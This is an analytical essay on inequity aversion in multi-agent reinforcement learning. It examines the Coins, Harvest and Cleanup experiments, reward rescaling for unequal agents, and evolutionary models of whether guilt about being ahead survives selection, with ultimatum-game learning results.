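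Plain learners in Coins with unequal pay took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked worst for the better-paid agent. In the other version of Coins, the stronger agent's power worked against it under plain learning, and it earned less than the ordinary agent. Each time it took the ordinary agent's coin, the grid produced only coins of the stronger agent's colour, and the ordinary agent took most of those at the stronger agent's expense. Greater power therefore doesn't always bring higher earnings. Inequity aversion improved cooperation in this version too.

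Demir and colleagues also tested agents with a social value orientation of 45 degrees, which in their version penalises any inequality in earnings. In Harvest with unequal pay, the better-paid and worse-paid agents fired equally often, but the better-paid ones spent more time out of the game. The worse-paid agents were therefore targeting the better-paid ones, as the arithmetic above would predict for envious agents.

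### Which aversion failed

Every inequity-averse agent in these experiments had both aversions, so the results don't separate their effects. The weights suggest which one mattered in each game.

In Harvest, α was 60 times as large as β. In the example above, guilt lowers the richer agent's reward by about a sixth, while envy lowers the poorer agent's reward by 30 times its original value. Aversion to being behind therefore probably caused the poorer agents' failure, and the experiment provides little evidence about guilt in agents that are always ahead.

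Coins is a closer test of guilt, because β was 0.1 and α only 0.05. With these weights, an agent loses about 0.92 points over the life of the trace for each point of lead. Suppose the two agents are level and nothing else happens while the traces fade. If the better-rewarded agent takes the other's coin, it gains 1.5 points and moves 2.5 ahead, for a net loss of 0.8. If the other agent takes the better-rewarded one's coin, it gains 0.5 and moves 3.5 ahead, for a net loss of 2.7. Guilt deters the better-rewarded agent much less, because that agent gains more from taking a coin and does less damage. This may be why it cooperated less, although Demir and colleagues did not test the explanation.

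In one version of Cleanup, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did. Mohamed and colleagues kept the weak penalty for being ahead that had been selected for equal agents, and those two ended with about twice the return. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but nobody has tried one in agents with unequal rewards.

### The case against equal earnings

Demir and colleagues argue that equal earnings is the wrong goal when agents differ. They compare it to a tax that takes the same amount from everyone, which looks equal but is harder on people with low incomes. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, with the first prisoner's listed first.

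| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The first prisoner is ahead in every outcome, with a shorter prison sentence than the second, even when it cooperates and the second defects. Comparing their sentences would therefore suggest that the first prisoner is taking advantage of the second.

With these payoffs, the first prisoner saves a year by defecting, whatever the second does, but moves three years further ahead. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, it therefore always cooperates if β, the weight it places on being ahead, is above 1/3. The second prisoner also saves a year by defecting and gets three years closer to the first, so aversion to being behind gives it a further reason to defect. The stable outcome is then that the first prisoner cooperates and the second exploits it by defecting. They serve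 eight years between them, instead of the seven they would serve if both cooperated.

This outcome makes the two prison sentences more equal, so one could defend it as compensation for the second prisoner. But it rewards the second prisoner for defecting and adds a year to the pair's total time served. The defence also assumes that the additional five years are an injustice the first prisoner ought to help make up for, and the payoffs alone don't show that.

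### Measuring each agent against its own range

Demir and colleagues propose judging each agent's result relative to its own best and worst results. In the example, each prisoner's worst outcome becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. Both prisoners then get 0.33 from mutual defection and 0.67 from mutual cooperation, so they are level when they make the same choice.

In Coins and Harvest, the method rescales each agent's reward trace e:

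ê = (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values the agent's trace has reached so far. The penalties then compare the rescaled traces.

If the agents that receive rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 per apple eat the same number of apples at the same times, the higher-reward agent's trace is always three times as high, but its range is also three times as wide, so the rescaled traces are identical and both penalties disappear. The lower-reward agent no longer has a reason to attack a cooperative neighbour, and a higher-reward agent still incurs a penalty if it takes more than its usual share.

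The same calculation works even if one agent earns 3,000 times as much as the other, because the factor cancels whatever its size. The remedy makes cooperation easier by no longer treating a lasting advantage as a lead, so an agent that is permanently ahead has no reason to share any of that advantage. Someone who objects only to free riding should welcome this, but it also removes the only part of the reward that opposed the advantage itself.

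The rescaling also depends on what an agent has achieved, which can differ from what it could have achieved. If a stronger group has always kept an agent away from the dense patches, the agent's highest trace is low, so it appears to be doing well whenever it gets a few apples. But an agent that had a single good spell early on keeps a wide range, so its later deprivation still shows. In Dictate, the right agent has no apples until the left one sends some. Until then, the right agent, which most needs help, has highest and lowest traces of zero, so the formula divides by zero.

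### Heavier weights for stronger agents

The second remedy multiplies an agent's α and β by a factor the designer chooses for each type of agent. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence over the environment should meet a higher standard, just as people expect more from those with greater wealth or power.

In Harvest, the factor was 4 for poorer and ordinary agents and 6 for those with better pay or a wider beam. In Coins with unequal pay, it was 4 for the poorer agent and 12 for the better-paid one. But in the other version of Coins, the factor was 13.5 for the ordinary agent and 8 for the stronger one, the opposite of the stated principle.

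The factor also makes stronger agents more envious. A better-rewarded agent in Harvest ends up with β = 0.3 but also α = 18, so it has more reason to attack whenever it falls behind. Raising only β would fit the argument better. Heavier weights also don't restore the aversion to lasting advantage, because a gap of zero produces no penalty at any weight. Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn these factors during training, but an advantaged agent might then learn to lower its own factor.

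A third change lets agents work without full information. Each agent reads the rescaled traces of the agents it can see, and those agents give it older estimates of the other agents' traces.

With all three changes, both groups in Harvest with unequal pay stayed active and fired less. In Coins with unequal pay, each agent learned to take only its own coins. The differences between wide-beam and ordinary agents also disappeared.

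Demir and colleagues compared only the full package with standard inequity aversion, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. Rescaling puts every trace between 0 and 1, which shrinks the gaps, but the factors make the penalties larger again. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two groups had similar ranges, so rescaling could have done little to correct for the wider beam. The heavier weights or some other effect of the package must explain much of the improvement there. Running standard inequity aversion with the heavier weights, and rescaling without them, would help separate these effects.

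### Equal earnings or equal shares of potential

Bargaining theorists have long studied similar choices between standards of fairness. One of their rules, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained (*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, 2022), which is close to what the rescaling aims for. The table shows 100 apples divided between an agent that earns 1.5 per apple and one that earns 0.5, assuming that neither gets anything without an agreement.

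| Standard | Apples for each | Points for each | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100 and 0 | 150 and 0 | 150 |
| Same fraction of own maximum | 50 and 50 | 75 and 25 | 100 |
| Equal earnings | 25 and 75 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 75 |

When the agents split the apples evenly, one earns three times as much as the other. Equalizing their earnings instead would reduce the pair's total by a quarter.

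Whether to rescale the rewards depends partly on whether the two agents' points are comparable. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) note in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that theorists usually justify ignoring the scale of payoffs by assuming that nobody can compare utility between individuals. If a point is worth the same to both agents, the one that gets 1.5 is better off than the one that gets 0.5, and rescaling hides this. But if 1.5 and 0.5 are two ways of scoring the same benefit, neither agent is ahead, and rescaling removes a misleading difference. The reward traces would be identical in both cases, so the designer has to decide which one applies.

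Agents that follow different standards can also fail to cooperate, even if each standard is reasonable. In one of Stastny and colleagues' games, two agents can collect a coin together, but one of them benefits more. An inequity-averse standard lets the agent that benefits less sometimes take a coin alone to make up the difference. A partner trained to maximise the total may treat this as defection and punish it. Separately trained agents did much worse together when their standards differed than when they shared one. Agents that could switch standards did better, but a flexible agent ends up following the standard of a partner that won't switch.

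Human groups face a similar problem. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) gave one player 36 points per round and the other 12. In one version, both players received 20 points if their contributions reached a threshold, which was 24 points in total when their contributions counted equally. If each contributed 12, the richer player would end up with 44 points and the poorer player with 20. If each contributed half of their endowment, they would end up with 38 and 26. They would end up equal, with 32 each, only if the richer player contributed all 24, but that player would do better by keeping all 36. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often than pairs with equal endowments, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the players may have disagreed about which division was fair.

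People who are ahead may also favour the standard of fairness that suits them. In Zhou and Wang's *Income Inequality and Self-Serving Belief in Burden-Sharing* (2025), 550 participants judged how a group should pay for a public good when two members had 40 tokens and two had 20. Those who imagined having 40 tokens rated equal payments about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale than participants with no assigned role did, and rated asking richer members for a larger share less fair by a similar amount. Imagining having 20 tokens did not significantly change these ratings.

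## Whether selection on an agent's own earnings keeps the aversion

Unlike a person, a learning agent with a fixed β can't adjust its standard of fairness to suit its position. Other training processes can change β or omit the penalty, and an agent that is always ahead may then lose its aversion.

### What the training process can change

The table shows three kinds of training pressure on an agent whose sharing lowers its earnings.

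| What training changes | What counts as success | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, with the penalty in the reward | Earnings minus the penalty | β stays the same |
| The penalty weights | Earnings | Lower values of β spread |
| The policy, after the designer removes the penalty | Earnings | Sharing fades |

Hughes and colleagues kept the penalty in the reward throughout training, so training could not remove the aversion, even in an agent that was always ahead. But the aversion doesn't guarantee sharing. In Escape Room, for example, two agents left through the door in every episode despite their aversion to being ahead.

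Selection on the weights needs a population of agents with different values of β. Each agent learns with its own value, and a program then copies the weights of the most successful agents, with small random changes. A designer who tries several values and keeps the best does the same by hand. Hughes and colleagues chose their weights this way, but they were looking for cooperation in the group rather than high earnings in one agent.

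The effect of selection on β depends on whether the program ranks agents by their earnings or by the reward they train on. If the score includes the penalty for being ahead, an agent that is always ahead scores higher with a lower β, even if its behaviour stays the same. Selection would then push β below zero, where the penalty becomes a bonus. If the program counts only earnings, β affects the score only by changing the agent's behaviour.

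The remaining possibility is that the penalty teaches an agent to share and the designer then removes it and continues training. Suppose that the agent shares with probability p, and that sharing now costs c points and brings nothing back. With one decision and two options, a method such as A3C changes the network's score for sharing, relative to its score for keeping, by an average amount proportional to

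−c · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the agent almost always does the same thing, because it rarely finds out what the alternative pays. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. A habit that starts at 99% therefore takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%. Many algorithms also reward variety in an agent's actions, which makes it try keeping more often and speeds up the loss. A strong habit of sharing could thus outlast a short period of further training, but it would eventually fade. (This follows from the update rule. Hughes and colleagues don't report training their agents any further without the penalty.)

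### Why selection should remove the aversion

The argument that selection removes the aversion from an agent that is always ahead has three premises: sharing reduces the agent's earnings, the agent never receives anything from others' sharing, and selection depends only on the agent's own earnings.

Suppose the stronger agent in each pair earns 10 points a round, its partner earns nothing, and the stronger agent can give away as many points as it likes. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, it splits the points equally if β is above 0.5 and keeps them all if β is below 0.5. Sharers therefore earn 5 and keepers earn 10. If each stronger agent leaves copies in proportion to its earnings, and the copies are also stronger agents, the ratio of sharers to keepers halves every generation. If sharers start at 99% of the population, they fall to 44% after seven generations and below 1% after fourteen.

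Selection stops acting on β once no agent shares. An agent with β = 0.4 and one with β = 0 both keep everything, so they leave equally many copies. The population could end up full of agents that mind being ahead, but not enough to share. This aversion might matter if the game changed so that each point an agent gave up became three points for its partner. Agents with β above 0.25 would then share, and selection would start to remove weights above 0.25 too.

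An agent that is sometimes behind benefits from its partners' guilt about being ahead, but not from its own. In a large population with random partners, a selfish agent receives as much from others as a guilty one does and keeps what the guilty one gives away. Receiving therefore protects the aversion only if generosity reaches generous agents more often than selfish ones. That cannot happen if the generous agents are always ahead, but the aversion can also disappear when they are not.

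### Fines and lost partners

Sharing might not lower the stronger agent's earnings if keeping everything provokes the others to fine it. In the example, the agent gains 5 points by keeping all 10 instead of splitting them. If the fine is 50 points, as in Cleanup and Harvest, keeping everything lowers the agent's expected earnings once it raises the chance of a fine by more than 10 percentage points. The weaker agents might also leave an agent that doesn't share. If the stronger agent needs a partner to earn each 10 points, splitting them earns it more only if it attracts more than twice as many partners as it would by keeping everything.

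Both responses work only if the weaker agents can make the stronger one lose points. They can't fine an agent that their beams don't reach, and an agent that can earn its 10 points alone loses nothing when its partners leave. An advantage in power often puts an agent in one of these positions.

Even where the threat of a fine works, it preserves sharing but not necessarily guilt, because a selfish agent that expects a fine also shares and earns as much as a guilty one. Guilt could save an agent some fines early on, while a selfish agent is still learning what provokes them. But the selfish agent can stop sharing whenever nobody can fine it, while the guilty agent keeps giving up earnings. If both kinds are present, selection may well favour the selfish agent, though an observer who looked only at the shares might not notice the difference.

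### Preferences that others can see

A preference that makes an agent give up some earnings can also raise its earnings overall if others recognise the preference and treat the agent better. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which an agent's motivation determines what it does, but only its material success determines how far that motivation spreads (Güth and Napel, 2006, *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*).

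In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose some players are guilty, meaning they have β = 0.8 and no aversion to being behind, and the rest are selfish. If everyone can see everyone's preferences, two guilty players can cooperate and earn 3 each, while a guilty player defects against a selfish one. If preferences are hidden, a guilty player has to treat all partners alike, and it cooperates only if at least a third of them are guilty.

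| Preferences | Guilty share of the population | Guilty player earns | Selfish player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 90% | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hidden | 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Hidden | 30% | 1 | 1 |

Guilt spreads when other players can see it, but when it is hidden it declines until less than a third of players have it. Those players then defect too and earn the same as everyone else, so some guilt survives here as well, though it no longer has any effect.

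*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proved general results of this kind for two-player games with random matching. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only its own choice. When a stronger agent's partner can't respond, the only such outcome is that the stronger agent keeps everything.

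In the prisoner's dilemma, a guilty player gets 3 instead of 1 because its partner sees the guilt and decides to cooperate. When the stronger agent divides its 10 points, the weaker one has no decision to make, so it can't reward any guilt it sees. Visible guilt can even be a handicap, because other agents may demand more from an agent that they know will give way. Alger and Weibull (2013) point out in *Homo Moralis* that a social preference can be a strategic advantage or disadvantage when others know about it.

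In the 2018 experiments, agents could see one another's reward traces. An agent could tell from these who was ahead, but would have to infer from behaviour whether another agent felt guilty about being ahead. A stronger agent that shares out of guilt may behave the same as one that shares to avoid a fine until the threat of the fine is removed.

### Partners of the same type

Alger and Weibull assume that preferences are hidden and ask what happens when matching isn't random. They summarise the matching process with an index σ, the probability that a player with a new and still very rare preference meets another player who has it. Under random matching in a large population, σ is zero. For siblings who inherit their preferences from a randomly chosen parent, it is 1/2. In another of their examples, business students form partnerships after graduating, half of them with classmates. If a new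 teacher changes the ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, σ is about 0.2.

The preference that withstands invasion by rare newcomers is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

with κ equal to σ. Here π(x, y) is a player's material payoff when it chooses x and its partner chooses y. The second term is what the player would earn if its partner made the same choice. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the player is selfish, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did the same.

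So selfishness is stable under random matching if the selfish player has a single best choice, and it is unstable in many games when σ is positive. But a little assortment may not be enough to produce cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, a player never cooperates if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. The business partners, at 0.2, would therefore defect, while siblings, at 1/2, would cooperate two thirds of the time.

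This differs from inequity aversion, even where it leads to the same behaviour, because the formula doesn't compare the player's earnings with its partner's. Alger and Weibull stress that it is distinct from any preference about how payoffs are distributed, including inequity aversion and altruism. Their theory explains how cooperation can survive selection, but it doesn't show that β survives.

It also assumes that each player is equally likely to be in either role. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides which of two players is rich, and the rich one may give some of its wealth to the other. If w_H and w_L are the two wealth levels and v(w) is the benefit from wealth w, a player that gives part of its wealth chooses the gift x that satisfies

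v′(w_H − x) = κ · v′(w_L + x)

The left side is the value the giver loses by giving the last bit of the gift. The right side is the value of that bit to a poor player, weighted by κ. Suppose the two players have wealth of 8 and 2, and v is the logarithm of wealth. If κ = 1, the richer player gives 3 and both end up with 5. The gift falls to 1.33 at κ = 1/2 and to zero at κ = 1/4 or below.

The right side exists only because the giver might have been the poor one. An agent that is always rich never receives such a gift, so for that agent the right side disappears and giving is a pure loss, whatever the value of κ. This extension isn't in the paper, but it follows directly from the payoffs. Permanence matters because assortment can repay generosity only in rounds where the generous agent is poor.

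### Separate populations for the strong and the weak

In Alger and Weibull's model, players who can tell which group a partner belongs to will treat the groups differently. A new preference usually starts in one group, so a player who has it never meets anyone in another group who shares it. The stable degree of morality is therefore zero between groups, but it can be positive within a group. If strong and weak agents are recognisably different, strong agents might be considerate towards each other and selfish towards the weak.

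*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) gives each role its own population, which better fits a setting where one role stays stronger. A strong agent's preference then competes only with those of other strong agents. Caring only about one's own payoff always has an advantage when preferences are hidden, but that advantage can disappear if others have even a small chance of seeing an agent's preferences.

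This isn't much help to the weaker agent, even though it sounds encouraging for guilt. The theory shows that with separate populations and visible preferences, stable outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could earn more without someone else earning less. This rules out waste but doesn't limit inequality, since splitting 10 points into 10 and 0 is as Pareto efficient as splitting them into 5 and 5.

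A preference might still survive if it harms the strong agent in one game but helps it in another. *The evolution of inequality aversion in a simplified game of life* combines a social dilemma, a coordination problem and a problem of distribution. Inequality-averse players have an advantage in the dilemma alone, but in the distribution problem alone, inequality aversion hurts the players whom the problem favours. When the model combines the games, selfishness and inequality aversion can coexist even among the favoured players.

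With the figures used above, when almost everyone is guilty, visible guilt earns a player about 2 extra points in the prisoner's dilemma, but the stronger agent loses 5 points to it when there are 10 to divide. The aversion then raises an agent's earnings only if more than 71% of rounds are prisoner's dilemmas. The same β also has to apply to both games, because otherwise selection would keep the aversion in the prisoner's dilemma and remove it when points are divided.

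Güth and Napel find that the survival of inequality aversion depends on this ability to tell games apart, and also on how one defines the aversion. Even when players can't adjust their preferences to the game, the aversion doesn't always survive. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel modelled such players in both the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, and the dictator game, in which the other player has no say. In *Reciprocity* (2006), they report that a strong preference for reciprocity evolves, but little interest in equality for its own sake.

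The Fehr-Schmidt reward uses one β for every game, but this may not provide the necessary link between games. A program that evolves the reward could add a separate weight for each game, and a learned reward function might distinguish the games without anyone intending it.

### Evolving the reward itself

These models assume that players choose optimally given accurate beliefs about the population. Learning agents have to find their behaviour by trial and error while other agents are changing theirs. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) took up the question that the 2018 paper had left open. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, they tested selection on the motives of learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

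The population had 50 agents. In each episode, five of them played together for 1,000 steps, with 500 episodes running in parallel. The agents learned from the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward, as in 2018, but a small neural network now computed the intrinsic reward from the reward traces of all five players, with the agent's own trace always listed first. These traces lose 2.5% of their value per step, so they halve about every 27 steps, compared with every six under the constants borrowed earlier from Demir and colleagues.

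Agents learned their policies within their lifetimes, while their reward networks evolved more slowly. An agent's success was measured by a moving average of its returns from apples and fines, excluding the intrinsic reward. After the first 4 million steps, the program began to copy the more successful agents and make small random changes to their reward networks. It also evolved the learning rate and the strength of the bonus for varied actions.

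Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Return fell to about 0 | Return of about 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | Same as the baseline | Same as the baseline |
| One per agent, judged by its own return | Random | No better than the baseline | Moderately better |
| One per agent, judged by its own return | Cooperators together | Very high | Very high |
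| One for all five players, judged by the group's return | Random | As high as hand-set inequity aversion | As high as hand-set inequity aversion |

In Harvest, a group earns the baseline of 400 if everyone eats as fast as possible. When each agent had its own network and random partners, the networks tended to evolve to be selfish, as Wang and colleagues had expected from evolutionary theory. This condition is the closest in their experiment to selection on an agent's own earnings.

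To match cooperators, the program ranked the agents and grouped those with similar ranks. It ranked them in Cleanup by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far their return was below the group's average. Matching alone didn't help, because agents without a reward network had no social motive that evolution could change. It helped once each agent had a network that could respond to others' rewards.

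With the shared network, the five players had different policies but the same intrinsic reward function. The program selected policies by their own returns and networks by the group's total return. Agents no longer needed a reliable sign of who was cooperative.

Sharing a network gives the players the same motive and also makes selection depend on the group's earnings. These two effects are hard to separate in this design, because when all five players have the same network, their average earnings are one fifth of the group's total. In Alger and Weibull's terms, sharing sets σ to 1 for the network, because players who have it meet only others who have it. Their theory covers pairs, so the comparison is loose. Giving each agent its own network but selecting networks by the group's return would show whether the players also need to have the same motive, though Wang and colleagues don't report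 that condition.

Another version, in which the network's inputs were the players' predicted future rewards, did worse and was less stable, probably because the predictions had to become accurate before the network could be useful. In Harvest, it also led to more fines and less equality than shared networks that used past rewards. Individual networks led to more fines in Harvest too. The published error bands cover the agents within a population, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the whole evolution were rerun.

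### What the evolved networks rewarded

The intrinsic reward came from a network with two hidden units:

u = v₁ · max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

Here f is the list of the five reward traces, w₁ and w₂ are lists of weights on them, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. Wang and colleagues examined the shared networks that worked best and say that v₁ and v₂ roughly correspond to combinations of the two inequity aversions.

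In Cleanup, one of these two values evolved to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a simple motive, finding others' rewards rewarding, was enough. In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this game needed a more complex motive to keep agents from overexploiting the apples. In both games, the weights on the traces were arbitrary but positive.

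The Cleanup network is hard to interpret as an aversion to being ahead because its weights are positive. To penalize a lead, a network has to subtract the others' traces from the agent's own, which requires weights of opposite signs. With positive weights, each hidden unit can only rise when anyone earns more, including the agent itself. If just one unit matters and its v is positive, as Wang and colleagues' interpretation implies, the agent gains whenever anyone eats, which is closer to concern for the group's total than to guilt.

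The Harvest network could contain a comparison, because one unit adds to the reward while the other subtracts from it. But it could also work without one. Let S be the sum of the five traces, and suppose that the network computes

u = max(S + 3, 0) − 2 · max(S − 3, 0)

This reward rises with the group's recent harvest until S reaches 3 and falls after that. It would discourage the group from eating too fast, regardless of who was ahead. The numbers are invented, but the pattern of signs matches the one that evolved. Without all the weights, nobody can tell whether the Harvest network penalised leads, fast harvesting or both.

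Groups with the shared network had very equal earnings in Harvest, but this doesn't show whether selection kept the aversion either, because players with the same abilities would probably earn similar amounts under any motive that kept the apples growing. In Cleanup, equality was lower and less stable even when the group did well.

### Equal players and unequal ones

All players in this experiment had the same abilities and earned 1 point per apple. An agent could be ahead in one episode and behind in the next, so the experiment didn't test selection in an agent that is always ahead. It shows that selection on individual earnings can fail to produce a useful social motive even among equals. A permanently stronger agent has less to gain from such a motive, so the same selection is probably no more likely to produce one in that agent. But Wang and colleagues studied whether such motives emerge,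 and didn't test whether a strong aversion to being ahead disappears when agents start with it.

The arrangements that worked among equal agents might do little to keep the aversion when some agents earn more per apple than others. In the Harvest version of matching, an agent that earns more than average counts as uncooperative. If some agents earned 1.5 points per apple and others 0.5, as in the experiments by Demir and colleagues, the program would tend to group the higher earners together, however carefully they harvested. They would then rarely be ahead of anyone in their group. The ranking in Cleanup wouldn't have this problem, because it counts cleaning.

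Judging a shared network by the group's return has a different drawback. The same weights are used in strong and weak positions, so a strong agent's loss is subtracted from what the weak ones gain. Selection therefore favours a gift that raises the total, such as one where the strong agent gives up 1 point and the others gain 3 between them. It neither favours nor opposes a simple transfer of a point. But it works against a better-paid agent leaving an apple to a poorer one, because the first gives up 1.5 points and the second gains only 0.5. The group's total return would be highest if the better-paid agents ate and the poorer ones cleaned.

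A direct test would keep the strong and weak roles fixed, start both with a high β and let β evolve separately in each role. It could vary whether weak agents can fine strong ones, whether they can see β, and whether selection depends on individual or group returns. It should track β as well as the amount shared, because the threat of fines could keep a strong agent sharing after its β has fallen to zero, and an agent that no longer shares anything could still have a small positive β.

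## Whether taking turns in the stronger role produces fairness

An agent that is always ahead gets nothing back for sharing. If agents take turns in the stronger role, each sometimes depends on the other's generosity, so an agent that shares when ahead might benefit when it is behind. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) lists random alternation of roles among the known ways to reduce unfairness.

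John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a philosophical version of this idea, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) applies it to agents that must choose their plans before they know their positions. If each agent is equally likely to get any position, the choice of plans is a symmetric game even when some positions are much better than others, but it can still be a prisoner's dilemma.

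### A bargain that nothing enforces

Suppose two agents play many rounds, and each has an even chance of being the stronger one in any round. The stronger agent can keep everything or give up s points so that the other receives b·s points, with b above 1. The table shows an agent's average gain or loss per round.

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | (b − 1)s/2 | −s/2 |
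| Agent keeps | bs/2 | 0 |

With b = 3 and s = 1, two sharers gain 1 point each per round and two keepers gain nothing, but a keeper whose partner shares gains 1.5. An agent earns s/2 more by keeping than by sharing, whatever its partner does. Taking turns therefore creates a bargain that would benefit both agents, but each still earns more by breaking it.

Sharing can spread if sharers tend to meet each other. Let an agent meet its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Sharing costs s/2 per round. Compared with a keeper, a sharer also receives an extra r·bs/2, because it meets other sharers more often. Sharing therefore spreads only if

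r · b > 1

At b = 3, r must be above one third. Matching cooperators served the same purpose in Wang and colleagues' evolution experiment.

A partner that remembers can also enforce the bargain. Suppose both agents share until one keeps, after which neither shares again. After each round, another follows with probability δ. An agent that keeps saves s now and loses (b − 1)s/2 in each later round. Sharing does at least as well as keeping if δ is at least 2/(b + 1), which is 0.5 when b = 3.

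The agents don't need equal turns in the stronger role, but an agent gains less from mutual sharing the more often it is stronger. If it is stronger in a proportion q of the rounds, then on average it gives up qs per round by sharing and receives (1 − q)bs from a partner that also shares. At b = 3, it gains from mutual sharing only if q is below 0.75. At q = 0.7, the gain is so small that δ has to be at least 0.83 for sharing to be worthwhile. An agent that is always stronger has q = 1 and gains nothing at any b or δ.

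The bargain also disappears when b = 1, because a gift then only moves points from one agent to the other, and two agents that take equal turns earn the same average whether or not they share.

### Refusing a low offer

Most research on fairness between unequal roles uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money and a responder can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In a single round, a selfish responder should accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. But according to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, human proposers in Western countries most often offer 40% to 50%, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time.

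Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, tested whether selfish learning agents would also arrive at fair offers. Two Q-learning agents took turns as proposer and responder, and each learned only from its own payoffs. Each agent had one table of estimated action values for proposing and another for responding. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder chose one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it would accept. Both could see the offer and the threshold from the previous round.

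Fair offers and fair thresholds became dominant when agents changed their estimates slowly and weighted future rewards heavily. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, most pairs settled on 0.5 and the rest on 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues found that combinations that led to refusals disappeared first. Where the proposer offered half and the responder would have accepted less, the responder had no immediate reason to raise its threshold, and the proposer learned to lower its offer. The responder then sometimes tried demanding half. If the proposer gave in, both agents stayed with the fair division. If it didn't, the responder went back to accepting 0.3, and the pair stayed there.

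A responder that refuses a low offer l for k rounds loses l each round, but if the proposer then gives in, the responder gets 0.5 in every later round. Refusing for k rounds is worthwhile if 0.5γᵏ is at least l. The table shows this calculation for a responder that stays in its role, alongside the proportion of fair choices in the experiment.

| Low offer | Rounds it can afford to refuse at γ = 0.9 | Fair choices |
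|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 | Nearly all |
| 0.25 | 6 | About 80% |
| 0.45 | 1 | About half |

At γ = 0.1, a responder that refuses an offer of 0.3 loses more than it gains later, even if the proposer raises its offer after one round. In the experiment, agents with a low learning rate and this low γ settled on the low offer. Agents with a high γ but a learning rate of 0.9 overwrote their experience so quickly that fairness was unstable. With a high learning rate and a low γ, responders accepted almost anything and proposers chose almost at random.

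### The same result with fixed roles

Taking turns can't have made these agents fair, because neither would gain on average if both made fairer offers. The offer divides a fixed sum, so b = 1. If both agents always offer 0.3, each gets 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next, an average of 0.5. If both always offer half, they also average 0.5.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with roles drawn at random and with roles that never changed. The results were very similar to those with alternating roles. An agent that was always the proposer, and could have had 0.7 in every round, still usually offered half. The responder's power to refuse is enough to explain the equal offers.

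This is the closest published comparison to the one needed here, but a proposer is stronger only in a limited sense, because it earns nothing without the responder's consent. An agent with a stronger beam or better pay may not need anyone's consent.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes two related results. In one, agents playing an ultimatum game on a grid learned whether to raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds, and they became fairer when they valued past experience and future rewards. The other used a trust game, in which one agent can hand over points that then multiply, and its partner decides whether to return some. Agents that took turns in the two roles learned to trust and to repay under the same conditions. The review cautions that other models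 of learning might produce the same behaviour.

Experiments with imitation instead of reinforcement learning give more support to changing roles, but they compare two ways of changing roles rather than changing roles with fixed ones. In Iranzo, Floría and colleagues' *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* (2012), 2,500 players on a network copied more successful neighbours. When chance assigned the roles and each player met only a few others, offers and acceptance thresholds moved close together and stayed well above the minimum. In the comparison condition, each pair played once in each role, and strategies stopped changing while many different ones remained. Both conditions gave players equal turns on average, but random assignment added luck, which helped new strategies displace those of players with many connections. Iranzo and colleagues leave permanent differences in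 role for further research and note that reinforcement learning might behave differently.

### How insisting on fairness can disappear

In the model by Mandal and colleagues, the players who make offers and the players who accept them belong to separate populations and never swap roles. Both players choose at the same time between half the sum and a low amount, and each can react to the other's last choice.

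One fair pair consists of an offerer that matches the accepter's last demand and an accepter that always demands half. It can withstand invasion by a pair that always chooses the low amount, however long the game lasts. The result is different if the accepter also gives way, by matching the last offer. A greedy offerer then gets nothing in the first round and the larger share in every round after that. If h is the fair offer, l the low one and δ the chance of another round, this pair withstands the greedy one only if

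δ < (1 − h)/(1 − l)

With h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, δ has to be below 0.53, so the game can last only about two rounds on average. Longer games benefit the greedy offerer here, although they usually help cooperation.

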